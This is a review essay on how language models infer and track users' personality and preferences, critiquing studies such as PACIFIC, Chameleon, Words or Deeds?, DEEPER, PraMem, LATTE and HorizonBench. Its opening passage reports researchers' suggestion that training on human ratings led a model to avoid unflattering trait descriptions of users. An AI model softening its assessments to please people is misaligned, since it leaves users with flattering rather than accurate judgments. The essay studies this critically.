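When Zhao, Li and colleagues had the model name the trait behind a preference, it was right 54.5% of the time. It identified high conscientiousness in every case, but low neuroticism in only 40% of cases and low agreeableness in 5%. The researchers blame the errors on social desirability, the tendency to give answers that people approve of. In personality research, "low openness" describes a fondness for routine and tradition, but it sounds like a criticism. Training on human ratings rewards politeness and may have taught the model to avoid unflattering descriptions of people.

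In support of this explanation, the model recognised low agreeableness 92% of the time and low neuroticism 91% of the time when it judged an answer option instead of a user's preference. It seems to have been able to identify these traits but less likely to attribute them to a person. Similarly, *Mind Reading or Misreading?* describes a study in which GPT-4 often rated people "high" on a trait and rarely "low", and the models in the interview study favoured moderate to high ratings.

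The researchers conclude that this misreading leads to poor recommendations for people with low traits, such as suggesting novelty to someone who likes routine. But in their own tests, Gemma did better on low traits than high ones when it had the preferences themselves. With five trait-aligned preferences and no labels, it averaged 74.5% on the five low directions and 51.5% on the five high ones. It could use "I always go back to the same hotel" without classifying the user as low in openness. Its score fell to 37.75% when it had only trait labels for the user and the options. Llama 3 8B scored 8.75% with only labels, far below chance, presumably because it used them but read them wrongly. An assistant that reduces a user's history to trait scores would discard the stated preferences, which these models handle best.

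### A test built from traits

Much of PACIFIC's result follows from how it selected questions. It kept a question only if the right answer showed the same trait direction as the hidden preference and the wrong answers did not clearly show it. Given only the trait labels and no preferences, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer 97.75% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 97.25%. Personality therefore almost completely determines the right answer in PACIFIC, whereas in studies of real people it accounts for a few per cent of the variation in taste. The annotators' 95% agreement does not show that real preferences follow personality this closely, because they checked whether a preference sounds extraverted, for example, and not whether extraverts hold it.

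PrefEval was not designed around personality, yet trait-aligned preferences still outperformed mixed ones on it, by 82.5% to 67.5%. This 15-point advantage is less than half the 34-point advantage on PACIFIC, which suggests that PACIFIC's design inflated the effect but did not create all of it.

The replication covers only six of the ten trait directions, because PrefEval has too few preferences that reflect the other four, such as high extraversion and low agreeableness. Stray preferences also did more harm in the replication. Adding two of them to the five aligned ones lowered Gemma's score by 9.6 points, almost two-thirds of the advantage that aligned preferences had over mixed ones. An assistant that misjudged the user's traits would constantly introduce stray preferences like these.

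The more serious limitation is that neither dataset records several preferences from the same person. The "user" in the trait-aligned condition is a set of separate statements that share a label. Five remarks about avoiding noise, queues and parties would help a model choose a quiet seat even if extraversion were not a real trait, because the remarks resemble the answer. Mixed preferences are also an unfair comparison, because they combine the tastes of several imaginary people, while a real history belongs to one person. A convincing test would give real people a personality questionnaire, collect their preferences, and compare retrieval by trait with retrieval by subject from each person's own history.

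### How much people vary between situations

Another objection is that people may not behave consistently enough for a trait to be much of a guide to any one request. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called Chameleon to measure this in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*. It contains 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three from each user, all in different forums. The researchers used two methods to score each post on 26 scales, covering the Big Five, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. SEANCE counts words from emotional and social word lists, while LangExtract has GPT-4o pick out revealing phrases. In both cases, GPT-4o then filled in psychological questionnaires as if it had written the post.

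The analysis follows a standard model from personality psychology, which splits each score into three parts:

$$\psi_{u,c} = \tau_u + \zeta_{u,c} + \varepsilon_{u,c}$$

The score of user $u$ in context $c$ is the sum of the user's trait $\tau_u$, which stays the same everywhere, the state $\zeta_{u,c}$ that the context brings out, and measurement error $\varepsilon_{u,c}$. The intraclass correlation is the trait's share of the total variance:

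$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{Var}(\tau)}{\text{Var}(\tau) + \text{Var}(\zeta) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

The share of variance between authors would be 1 if each person's posts scored the same in every forum, and 0 if knowing the author told us nothing about a post's score. Harry and colleagues report an average of 0.26 for SEANCE and 0.28 for LangExtract. They conclude that 72% to 74% of the variance lies within persons, and that context has two to three times as much influence on how people come across as stable differences between them do.

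The formula does not support the last step because state and error appear together in the denominator. With one score per post from each method, the analysis estimates only their sum. The 72% to 74% therefore includes everything the trait does not explain, including scoring mistakes.

Those mistakes may be very large. The two methods' scores for the same posts on a single scale, such as extraversion, correlate at only 0.06 on average. If both methods measured the same thing with independent errors of equal size, only 6% of the variance in scores would be real, trait and state together, and the other 94% would be error. The methods may instead capture different but real aspects of a post, in which case they are not both measuring extraversion.

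Harry and colleagues point out that the two methods agree much better, at 0.71, on a post's overall profile across all 26 scales. But some scales run higher than others for nearly everyone. Most people's answers suggest more benevolence than love of gambling, for example, so the profiles of two unrelated posts would also look alike. The agreement probably reflects this average profile more than anything particular to the post's author.

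The figure for traits is unreliable too, because each user has only three posts. Suppose that posts by the same user had nothing in common. The averages of three posts would still differ between users by chance, with a third of the variance of single posts. An analysis that mistook this for a difference between people would report

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1} = 0.25$$

The SEANCE figures for the 26 scales all lie between 0.25 and 0.27. Noise would produce this similarity here, although the paper treats it as evidence against noise. The researchers call the 26% a likely upper bound in their limitations section. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, later corrected for the bias and found an average of 0.013 for the Big Five, so almost nothing in these SEANCE scores is a stable property of the user.

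Some of the variation within a person is real. Both methods gave higher neuroticism scores to posts in forums about depression and suicide, and higher scores for security and achievement to posts about personal finance. Even here, it is hard to tell whether the scores reflect the writer's state of mind or the subject of the post, because someone asking about a pension will write about security whatever their mood.

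### Six profiles, three language models and three reward models

Harry and colleagues also tested whether AI systems respond to differences in psychological state. They grouped the posts into six types, such as "distressed and vulnerable" and "driven and assertive", and wrote a profile for each. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B then answered 127 questions about public issues and everyday dilemmas, both with each profile and without any profile.

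Adding any profile changed the answers by a similar amount, between 19.4% and 21.9% on a measure of similarity in meaning. The researchers call the models "state-blind" and conclude that a panicking user and a confident one get essentially the same reply.

The prompt, however, told the model that it *was* the person in the profile and should respond authentically. The experiment therefore tested how well models impersonate people, not how they treat a distressed user. Its main comparison is also weak, because six answers can be equally far from the original and still differ from one another, as some did. When asked whether military strength is the best way to ensure peace, Llama playing the distressed user worried about overthinking, while Llama playing the nonconformist laughed and rejected the idea.

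To test reward models, the researchers had three of them score answers that GPT-4o had written without a profile. Each model scored the same answers with each profile and with none. With the distressed profile, ArmoRM's scores rose by 0.76 standard deviations, while Skywork's fell by 1.12 and DeBERTa's by 1.08. A developer who trained an assistant with ArmoRM instead of Skywork would train it to respond differently to the same information, probably without knowing it.

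For each reward model, all six profiles moved scores in the same direction, although the paper presents the result as a paradox about vulnerable users, whom one model favours and another penalises. Skywork's scores fell by between 1.02 and 1.12 with every profile, so most of the drop came from the presence of a profile. In the memory study, the choices of a related model, Skywork-Reward-V2, similarly reversed depending on whether its input included the user's memories.

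Harry and colleagues propose that scores should stay the same for every user, which is also doubtful. They want assistants to reassure anxious users and give confident ones direct advice, but a reward model that gave an answer the same score for both could never train an assistant to do that. The problem with these models is that they disagree for no evident reason, not that the user affects the score.

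### Many occasions and one occasion

Chameleon has flaws, but studies that ask people several times a day how they are behaving also find that most variation lies within persons. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* followed more than 900 people for six days and found that the share of variation between persons was 0.16 for extraversion and 0.26 for neuroticism and agreeableness. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* gives a range of 0.18 to 0.33 from earlier work. An intraclass correlation of 0.27 is therefore realistic for self-reported behaviour, though Chameleon's posts do not establish it for text.

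Such a figure is compatible with stable traits because states and errors tend to cancel over many occasions. Let $\rho$ be the intraclass correlation. Averaging $k$ occasions leaves the trait's variance at $\rho$ and divides the rest, $1-\rho$, by $k$. The trait's share of the average's variance, which is its reliability, is then

$$R_k = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

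This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The table applies it to posts and adds how often the average of those posts would correctly predict whether the person's next post falls above or below the general average:

| Posts | Reliability if $\rho = 0.27$ | Correct about the next post if $\rho = 0.27$ | Reliability if $\rho = 0.013$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 59% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 64% | 0.06 |
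| 10 | 0.79 | 65% | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 66% | 0.25 |

With 25 posts, the trait estimate is very good, but predictions about the next post are hardly better than with five. Even perfect knowledge of the trait would give only 67%, because most of the variance on any single occasion comes from something else. A long history can therefore reveal a person's trait and still be a poor guide to a single choice, such as what they want for dinner tonight.

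Averaging has the same effect in real data. In *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?*, a single report of an emotion had a median intraclass correlation of 0.255, while the reliability of each student's average was 0.82. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, people's average trait-related experiences in one week correlated at 0.93 or more with their averages the next week.

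The last column shows how much reliability depends on the quality of the scores. With Chameleon's corrected figure, 25 posts give a reliability of only 0.25, and reaching 0.90 would take almost 700. Averaging also works only if the occasions are a fair sample of the person's life. An average over fifty work emails describes how the user behaves at work, and someone who writes carefully structured reports may still want no plan for a weekend in Lisbon.

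### When a profile makes people too consistent

A stored personality profile can make a model overlook these differences between situations. Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5 simulate the Chameleon users from fixed profiles of their values, motivation and attitudes to risk. In the simulation, 91% of the variance in Big Five scores was between people, compared with about 1% in the real posts. Naming the forum lowered this share only to 80%. Choosing an identity to suit the forum and then having the model act it out lowered it to 28.5%.

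The third design made simulated users more variable, but not in ways that matched the real users. Harry and Feng measured whether each simulated user departed from the typical pattern in the same situations as its real counterpart. The average correlation was 0.026 with fixed profiles and 0.004 with changing identities. These results don't rule out such individual patterns, because the real scores are so noisy that even a perfect simulation would have done poorly.

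They also prove a limit on fixed profiles. If neither the profile nor the situations in which we observe a person contain information about how that person departs from their type in different situations, no model can reproduce those departures, however large the model or long the profile. The proof does not cover profiles that draw on the person's own behaviour across situations, which an assistant's memory can record. For example, "likes crowds at concerts, avoids them on holiday" includes information that "high in extraversion" leaves out.

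### What a trait is worth as evidence

An assistant can still use personality as weak evidence and combine it with everything else it knows. If a trait correlates with a taste at 0.30, 60% of people above average on the trait are above average on the taste, so the trait multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the assistant has inferred the trait from text, and the inferred trait correlates with the actual one at 0.27, the factor falls to about 1.1. Even if one choice in five is a slip, a direct choice by the user multiplies the odds by 4. Personality therefore matters most when the assistant has no direct evidence, and one or two relevant choices outweigh it.

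Using personality as a filter is riskier. With a correlation of 0.30, 40% of people above average on the trait are below average on the taste. A filter that keeps only trait-consistent preferences would treat their real tastes as errors, much as pooling does to users in the minority. An extravert who said they like small, quiet hotels would keep getting large, lively ones because the filter would remove that remark.

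The same arithmetic applies to the vegetarian whose account booked a steakhouse. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the user's diet has really changed at 20%, and that people as open to experience as this user are 1.5 times as likely as others to make that change. Knowing the user's openness for certain would raise the estimate to 27%. If someone who has given up vegetarianism is four times as likely to order steak as someone who has not, a single steak order would raise the estimate from 20% to 50%.

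## Predicting a user's behaviour over time as personality varies

Even an up-to-date personality estimate is weak evidence about a single choice, and personality itself may vary. Researchers use "changing personality" to mean three different things. A user's traits can change slowly, as when someone becomes more conscientious after starting work. The same user can also act differently in different situations, which counts as a change of state in the trait–state model. The assistant's personality can change too, and users may treat a warm assistant differently from a pushy one even though their own traits are the same. An assistant should revise its description of the user only when the user's traits change. In the second case it should record the situation, and in the third, which assistant the user was dealing with.

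Most of the evidence does not concern slow change in real users. The best-controlled experiment varied the agent's personality. Several systems revise a description of the user as they observe new behaviour, but their developers did not measure anyone's personality, so a revision could reflect a changed trait, a new situation or better information. Studies of how life events affect personality in language models use simulated people. Atherton and colleagues followed real people's traits for 12 years, but not to predict what they would want from an assistant. One human study of changing preferences lasted 13 weeks, whereas traits change over years.

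### Promises and past decisions

In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict what people will do from what they say and what they have done before. Forty-two students at a Chinese university filled in a Big Five questionnaire and then played a six-round game against each of five AI agents in random order, giving 1,260 rounds in total. Each agent was GPT-4o, instructed to show an extreme level of one Big Five trait and to maximise its own score.

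In each round, the player and the agent could talk before choosing to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 2 points. If both defected, neither got any. A player who defected against a cooperating agent got 3 points and the agent got none, so players had a reason to promise cooperation and then defect. They cooperated in 82.4% of first rounds but 42.4% of last rounds, when the agent could no longer retaliate.

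Eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, then predicted the players' decisions. The researchers showed the models the decisions in earlier rounds, the conversations, or both. They tested the predictions on only the second to fifth games, because the first had no earlier game to learn from.

The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gave a higher chance of cooperation to a randomly chosen round in which the player cooperated than to one in which the player defected. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Past decisions alone gave an AUC of 0.80, dialogue alone 0.70, and both together 0.79. Dialogue alone was therefore better than guessing, but adding it to the past decisions did not improve the predictions.

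The conversations did change which rounds the models got wrong. In 646 rounds, the player said what they would do. These are the models' accuracies when they saw the earlier decisions in the current game, with and without the current round's dialogue:

| What the player did | Rounds | Decisions only | Decisions and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the statement | 470 | 76% | 95% |
| Broke the statement | 176 | 65% | 17% |
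| Either | 646 | 73% | 74% |

Treating every statement as true would have been correct in 470 of the 646 rounds, also 73%. When given the dialogue, the models did barely better than this.

### How much a promise is worth

Some broken promises are impossible to foresee, so poor accuracy on them does not by itself prove that the models trusted promises too much. A better test comes from 53 rounds in which players announced a decision they had not yet made in that game, for example when someone who had only defected promised to cooperate. Given only past decisions, the models predicted a 13% chance that players would do what they had announced. Adding the dialogue raised this to 69%, but players followed through 40% of the time.

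Converting the percentages to odds shows how strongly the models treated the statement as evidence, and how strong it should have been to produce the observed rate:

$$\frac{0.69/0.31}{0.13/0.87} \approx 15 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.40/0.60}{0.13/0.87} \approx 4.5$$

The models multiplied the odds by about 15 when 4.5 would have been right, so they treated the statement as about three times stronger evidence than it was. This estimate is rough because it uses averages and assumes that 13% was the right starting point. The 53 rounds also came from only 20 players. The 95% interval for the share of statements kept runs from 25% to 58%, so the models could have overstated the evidence by a factor of anywhere from 1.6 to 6.7. Ignoring the statements would also have been a mistake, since 13% is well below the bottom of that interval.

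A further experiment shows how easily an announced decision swayed the models' predictions. In rounds where the player had not announced a decision, the researchers added a sentence announcing one. The models' accuracy rose from 75% to 98% when the added sentence matched what the player went on to do, and fell to 8% when it did not.

The models also made too little use of a player's record of broken promises. Players who had already broken their word in a game cooperated in 29% of later rounds. The models predicted 60% from past decisions and still predicted 49% after reading the earlier conversations. Those conversations contained the promises but not whether the player had kept them, so the researchers added a list of what the player had said and then done in each earlier round, which lowered the prediction to 40%. For the 53 unprecedented announcements, the list lowered the predicted chance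 that players would keep them from 69% to 40%. This equals the observed rate, although with so few rounds the exact match is partly luck.

An assistant's memory could keep the same kind of list. For example, the note "plans to give up meat" is more useful next to "ordered steak twice since". The correction may need to be a different size for an assistant, though, because the players could gain by misleading the agent, while someone telling an assistant about a diet usually has no such motive. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and models that reason might weigh promises better.

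### The same user with a different agent

In the games used for prediction, players cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with the agreeable agent and 54.5% with the extraverted one. The models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%, even though they could see the agent's decisions and everything it had said. Underestimates for some agents and overestimates for others nearly cancelled out, so the average error over all five agents was only 0.1 percentage points, and a developer who checked only the overall rate would have missed the problem.

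The difference may arise partly because players responded to how often each agent cooperated, as well as to its personality. The agreeable agent cooperated in 89.3% of rounds and the extraverted one in 72.2%. These rates can't fully explain the difference, because the neurotic agent cooperated least, at 67.5%, yet players cooperated with it more than with the extraverted agent. Giving every agent the same sequence of decisions could separate the effect of personality from that of the agent's cooperation.

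Players who scored higher on the agent's main trait cooperated slightly more with it, so agreeable players cooperated more with the agreeable agent. Cooperation rose by 3 percentage points per standard deviation of the trait, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 6.0 points that Zhang and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran. The models' predictions hardly reflected this pattern, and giving the models the players' questionnaire scores removed only about a quarter of the resulting error.

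Suppose a company makes its assistant chattier and users start replying in single words. A memory system that ignores the assistant's new personality could infer that these users now prefer short answers to everything, when they are only trying to end the small talk.

### Rewriting a description of the user

Systems that follow a user over time often keep a written description of the user's tastes. When new behaviour arrives, most either rewrite the description from scratch or add to it, without checking whether the change improves predictions. *DEEPER Insight into Your User* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes DEEPER, a system that predicts the user's next ten ratings from the current description, compares the predictions with the real ratings, and rewrites the description based on the differences.

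A wrong prediction doesn't show what to change. If the description implied four stars for a film and the user gave it one, the plot, the pacing or the genre could be to blame. DEEPER's developers therefore trained a model to choose good revisions. For each user in the training data, the model wrote 15 candidate descriptions, and each received a score:

$$r = (e_{\text{before}} - e'_{\text{before}}) + (e_{\text{now}} - e'_{\text{now}}) + (e_{\text{next}} - e'_{\text{next}})$$

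Here $e$ is the average error in stars with the old description and $e'$ is the average error with the new one. The three terms cover the previous ten ratings, the ten that prompted the revision, and the ten that came afterwards. Direct preference optimisation then trained the model to prefer the high-scoring revisions. The later ratings are available only in training, where the whole history already exists, so in use the model has to revise without them.

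The researchers tested DEEPER on about 4,800 users' ratings of films, books, recipes and other products. Over four revisions, the prediction error fell by an average of 32.2%, compared with 9.28% for the best rival, which adds new behaviour to the old description. The errors in stars after the first revision suggest why:

| Description | Previous ten ratings | Latest ten | Next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
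| Before revision | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Best rival | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| DEEPER | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

Both methods fitted the latest ten ratings equally well, but the rival's description was hardly better than the old one at predicting new ratings. It had probably recorded details of those ten items instead of the tastes behind them. DEEPER needed training to succeed, since untrained models that directly revised descriptions made the predictions worse.

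Forty more ratings would improve the description even of a user whose tastes had stayed the same for years, so the falling error does not show that DEEPER can follow a user whose tastes change. Testing this would require comparing the errors before and after a known change in users' tastes.

### Keeping one odd event from rewriting the user

A system that revises its description of a user after every wrong prediction can overreact to a slip. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (Wu, 2026) describes IRIS, a system that tries to prevent this and works from conversations instead of ratings. IRIS revises the description only when a prediction is wrong by more than a set amount, and changes only the parts that seem responsible. If the new description differs too much in meaning from the old one, IRIS blends the two. Blending limits the damage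 from a misread remark, but it also slows the response to a real change, because the rule depends on the size of the revision and not the evidence for it.

Wu tested IRIS on 100 Reddit users who had judged whether the writer of a post was in the wrong. IRIS built a description of each user from their other posts and comments, then predicted their verdict. The verdicts were evenly split, so guessing would score 50%. IRIS scored 61%, compared with 58% for a model given no information about the user and 56% for one given the user's recent posts directly. IRIS's lead over the model without user information was only three users, which could easily be due to chance. In a smaller test on six autobiographies, the task was to recognise which of two statements the author had written, and a model given recent passages directly scored 94.4%, compared with 80.6% for IRIS.

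In *PraMem*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) test a system of the same name on records from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The system practises on the user's history. In each round, it picks a past moment, predicts what the user did next, checks the answer, and proposes changes to its memory. Every five rounds, it adopts only the changes that several proposals support. The memory holds both patterns in the user's behaviour and warnings about the model's own tendencies, such as giving too much weight to recent events.

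PraMem also tests each proposal before counting it. A language model rewrites the history so that the user behaves quite differently. If the proposal still seems to hold, it did not come from the user's behaviour, and PraMem discards it. The model also invents seven situations similar to the real one. If the proposal reveals which situation was real, it is too specific to be useful elsewhere.

On questions such as whether a user would click on an advert or buy a product, PraMem was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 73.5% for a model given only recent records. Most of these actions are probably rare, so a model can score well on accuracy by predicting that nothing will happen. The F1 score corrects for this by combining the share of predicted actions that happened with the share of actual actions that the model predicted. PraMem raised F1 from 24.7 to 31.6 out of 100. Without the rule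 that waits for several proposals to agree, F1 was 28.8, so the rule accounted for a good part of the gain. Agreement can still mislead if the same model makes the same mistake in every proposal. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it ran 80 rounds of practice for each user.

### Forecasting where a preference is heading

Revising a description brings it up to date with the latest behaviour, but a preference that is still moving will soon leave it behind. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LATTE*, instead forecast the user's next position from the direction of earlier changes. Their system, LATTE, converts each product review that the user has written into a list of numbers. It then subtracts a weighted average for other customers who had already reviewed the same product, giving more weight to those most like the user:

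$$p_t = \text{enc}(u_t) - \bar{q}_t$$

$\text{enc}(u_t)$ represents the user's review and $\bar{q}_t$ the other customers' reviews. Subtracting $\bar{q}_t$ from $\text{enc}(u_t)$ removes much of what the product itself contributes, such as the mention of fear in almost any review of a horror novel. A small neural network reads these differences in order and predicts the next one, which a language model receives as a single artificial word in its input.

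The paper's mathematical analysis explains when this should help. Suppose a preference moves by the same amount, $g$, between sessions, and each observation has random error with a variance of 1. After ten sessions, an assistant could estimate the eleventh position from the average of all ten, from the latest alone, or by extending a straight line through them. For a preference with one dimension, the expected squared errors are:

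| Movement per session ($g$) | Average of all ten | Latest only | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 1.31 | 1.04 | 0.47 |

The average is the best of the three for a user who is changing slowly or not at all, but the worst for one who is changing quickly. The straight line works for any steady change but overshoots if the user changes once and then stops. If a preference moved from 0 to 1 halfway through the ten sessions, the line would predict 1.33 for the eleventh instead of 1.

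To test LATTE, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write an Amazon customer's next review and compared it with the real one. They used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. LATTE averaged 0.259, compared with 0.245 for the best competing method and 0.219 for a conventional fixed profile. Averaging the same differences instead of forecasting from them gave 0.240, and using only the latest difference gave 0.222. For books, removing the subtraction lowered the score from 0.265 to 0.226. Forecasting therefore helped, but less than the subtraction did.

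These results concern how people write reviews, not their personality. LATTE also needs other people's responses to the same thing, which a private conversation with an assistant doesn't provide. Even on Amazon, only 19% to 24% of users had enough earlier reviews of items that other people had also reviewed.

### Summaries and detailed records

Whether an assistant should keep a summary depends on what it has to predict. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries with detailed records using 2,000 real accounts on a prediction market, where people bet money on future events. Models predicted which side of a bet an account would finally hold and, in a separate task, whether its next trade would be a purchase or a sale. They received the account's recent history, a written profile based on its past behaviour, or examples retrieved from other accounts.

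| Information about the account | Final side, GPT-5.4 | Final side, average of 11 models | Next trade, GPT-5.4 | Next trade, average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history | 70.8% | 66.4% | 75.4% | 66.1% |
| Written profile | 73.2% | 67.4% | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Examples from other accounts | 71.0% | 66.7% | 68.9% | 60.6% |

With no information about the account, the models were about 53% accurate on both tasks. Ten of the eleven models predicted the final side more accurately from profiles, while eight predicted the next trade more accurately from recent history. These differences in accuracy were small on average, but profiles had a clearer advantage in predicting how one-sided the account's final holding would be. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.13 with profiles and 0.22 with recent history.

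A summary of an account's tendencies is useful for predicting its final position, because that position combines many trades. The next trade depends more on what the account has just done, which a summary leaves out. Predictions of which side the account would end up on improved sharply with a modest amount of history, while predictions of how one-sided its holding would be became less accurate with very long histories. Predictions of the next trade kept improving up to the full history.

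A personal assistant could keep a record of both long-term preferences and recent behaviour. A note that the user usually prefers small hotels would help it plan a holiday next year, while the last few searches would better predict which hotel the user will book tonight. But the market data are a loose analogy, because several people may share an account, a program may run it, and traders have financial reasons to buy and sell that don't apply to choosing a hotel.

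### Simulated people and life events

Following real users through marriage, unemployment or retirement takes years, so some researchers simulate them. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) described 100 imaginary people who varied in gender, region and personality. Each of 11 language models played every person, answering a Big Five questionnaire before and after reflecting on one of 11 life events. The researchers compared the changes with those earlier studies had found in real people.

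The simulated people changed, but often in the wrong ways. Human studies suggest a direction of change for 27 combinations of an event and a trait. The typical response across models matched that direction in 14 and reversed it in 13. For example, real people tend to become less conscientious after retiring, but in the typical model, 64% of the simulated people became more conscientious and only 7% became less so. Traits with no clear human pattern changed about as often as the others. In a separate check on eight models, the changes were 1.6 to 9 times as large as those between two questionnaires with no event in between, so they were not just random variation in the answers.

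Wang and colleagues also conclude that the changes are the wrong size, because only 11% to 16% of them fell within the human range of about 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. But this range describes the average change across many people, and individuals vary much more. If people's scores have a standard deviation $s$ at both times and the two sets of scores correlate at $r$, the standard deviation of the changes is

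$$s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With $s = 0.7$, as in the paper, and the correlations of 0.66 to 0.80 from Atherton and colleagues' study, this gives a standard deviation of 0.44 to 0.58 points. If the standard deviation is 0.5 and the average change is 0.09, only about 8% of real people would fall within the range. The simulated people therefore did no worse on this measure than real people would.

The simulated people responded too much alike. The typical standard deviation of their changes was 0.19 points. The paper describes this as three to four times too small, but its benchmark seems to be how much people differ from one another at a single point in time. Compared with the estimated spread of real changes, the figure is two to three times too small. Gender and region made almost no difference to the responses.

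*PTCBENCH* (2026) tested how events and locations affect the personality of language models and agents. It found that models often changed in the same direction as people but by much more. In one of its systems, graduation and unemployment lowered conscientiousness by 16 to 18 points on the test's scale, whereas people tend to become more conscientious after graduating. The size of the changes seems to depend heavily on how researchers set up the simulation. A fixed description of a person, such as Wang and colleagues used, may keep the answers stable.

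Simulations are useful for testing an assistant's memory, as in HorizonBench, because the researcher decides when the user changes and can check whether the assistant detects it. They can also reveal a model's assumptions about people, such as that retirement makes them more organised. But they cannot show how real people change, and a developer who trained an assistant on these simulated retirees might teach it to offer stricter schedules to people who want looser ones.

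They are an even weaker guide to how a changed trait affects choices. Wang and colleagues had eight models make everyday decisions in character before and after each event. The correlations between changes in these decisions and changes in questionnaire scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.105. The models could describe a person as more conscientious after a promotion but have that person make much the same decisions as before.

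## Preference change: when old evidence is out of date

An assistant needs to know whether a user's preferences have changed, but it can manage without knowing whether their personality has. The vegetarian who gave up the diet in February is an example of preference change, because what they said in January was true then but is now out of date.

If the assistant still suggests risotto in April, it may have failed to retrieve a February conversation in which the user announced the change. Or it may have the whole history in its input and still treat the January statement as current. Better memory fixes the first problem but not the second, and it can make the second worse by keeping the old statement available.

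### When the user announces the change

Updating is easiest when the user says what has changed. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 people whose tastes change over as many as 60 conversations with a chatbot. A fan of Italian food, for instance, later says they now prefer Mediterranean cuisine. In the paper's test, PersonaMem, a model picks one of four replies, and the wrong ones use outdated or irrelevant information. The 15 models tested averaged 43%, and the best scored 52%.

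Accuracy varied widely with the kind of question. On average, models chose correctly 72% of the time when the reply had to recall why a preference had changed and 62% when it had to recount how the preference had developed. They chose correctly only 43% of the time both when the reply had to reflect the latest preference and when it had to recommend something that suited it. Models could therefore often recount a change that they did not act on. Jiang and colleagues suspect that recounting a preference's history makes a model work through the updates one by one. The format may also contribute, because a reply that recites the history gives a model more to check against the conversations than a reply that just assumes the latest preference.

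Some of the intended answers are debatable. When the user who now prefers Mediterranean food mentions a visit to an Italian restaurant, the intended reply expresses mild surprise. But the visit could be the first sign that the user's taste is changing back.

Two memory aids, similarity search and Mem0, made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini more accurate on this test with histories of about 32,000 tokens. Similarity search usually helped more. This makes sense when the user states the new preference, because "I prefer Mediterranean cuisine now" resembles a question about food.

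Recent models also seem fairly good at revising stored memories after a new conversation. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started from real chat logs and had GPT-5.2 write further conversations that confirmed, added to or changed what the user had said. GPT-5.2 also scored highest, with 0.78 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and surplus memories. This was close to the 0.84 that two human annotators reached when scored against each other. However, the score combines changed memories with new and unchanged ones, so it is weak evidence of how well models handle changes alone.

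### A history written from the answers

People often change their preferences without telling their assistant. Someone who becomes a chief executive, for example, may start to prefer blunt advice to Socratic questions. Researchers can't tell from real chat logs whether the assistant adapted, because nobody recorded what the user wanted at each point. *HorizonBench* therefore uses simulated users. A program first sets what each user wants on each date, and language models then write six months of conversation to match.

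The program gives each user a profile and a network of linked preferences, in which diet affects restaurant choices, which affect social plans. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. When one does, the program selects two to five linked preferences, and a language model writes an event that would plausibly change them all, along with the new preferences. A short conversation then mentions the event but not the new preferences. Later conversations are consistent with the new preferences, which the user may or may not reveal. Once a preference has gone unmentioned for more than 30 days, the program can insert a moment where the assistant's reply should reflect it and use that moment as a test question.

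Every question offers five replies, each suited to a different preference. If the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies always suits the old preference. This helps to separate forgetting from a failure to update, because a model that remembers the old preference but has not updated should be more likely to pick that reply than a model that has forgotten what the user said. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% of them would match the old preference.

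One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she likes the assistant to comfort her with stories. By December, after a fire at the restaurant and other events, her recorded preference is for step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The reply counted as correct is a three-step plan, while a story about walking to City Hall at dawn fits her old preference. This answer is open to doubt because a person could want stories after a breakup and a plan before a debate without having changed, in which case the preference depends on context.

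The finished test has 4,245 questions about 360 users, whose histories average about 163,000 tokens. Changed preferences account for 59% of the questions. The researchers generated 45,006 candidates and kept only those that five models all got wrong without the full history. This filter removes questions that a model could answer by picking the reply that sounds best, but it favours questions where the correct reply sounds wrong. This is how ten of the 25 models could score below 20%, the rate for random guessing.

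### Small gaps in a hard test

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%, against an average of 26.3%. All 25 models were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 4.2). When models got a changed preference wrong, they chose the old one 29.2% of the time (26.9% to 31.4%), compared with an expected 25%. The researchers conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what the user wants now are separate capabilities, and that current models lack the second.

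These averages alone give the conclusion only modest support. If the models had been as accurate on changed preferences as on unchanged ones, their overall average would have risen by less than two points. Even on unchanged preferences, they averaged only 27.9%. Those questions only require a model to find what the user said and choose a reply that fits, so most of the difficulty lies in retrieval, applying the preference, or the filter. The surplus of errors on the old preference is also only about 3% of all answers to questions about changed preferences.

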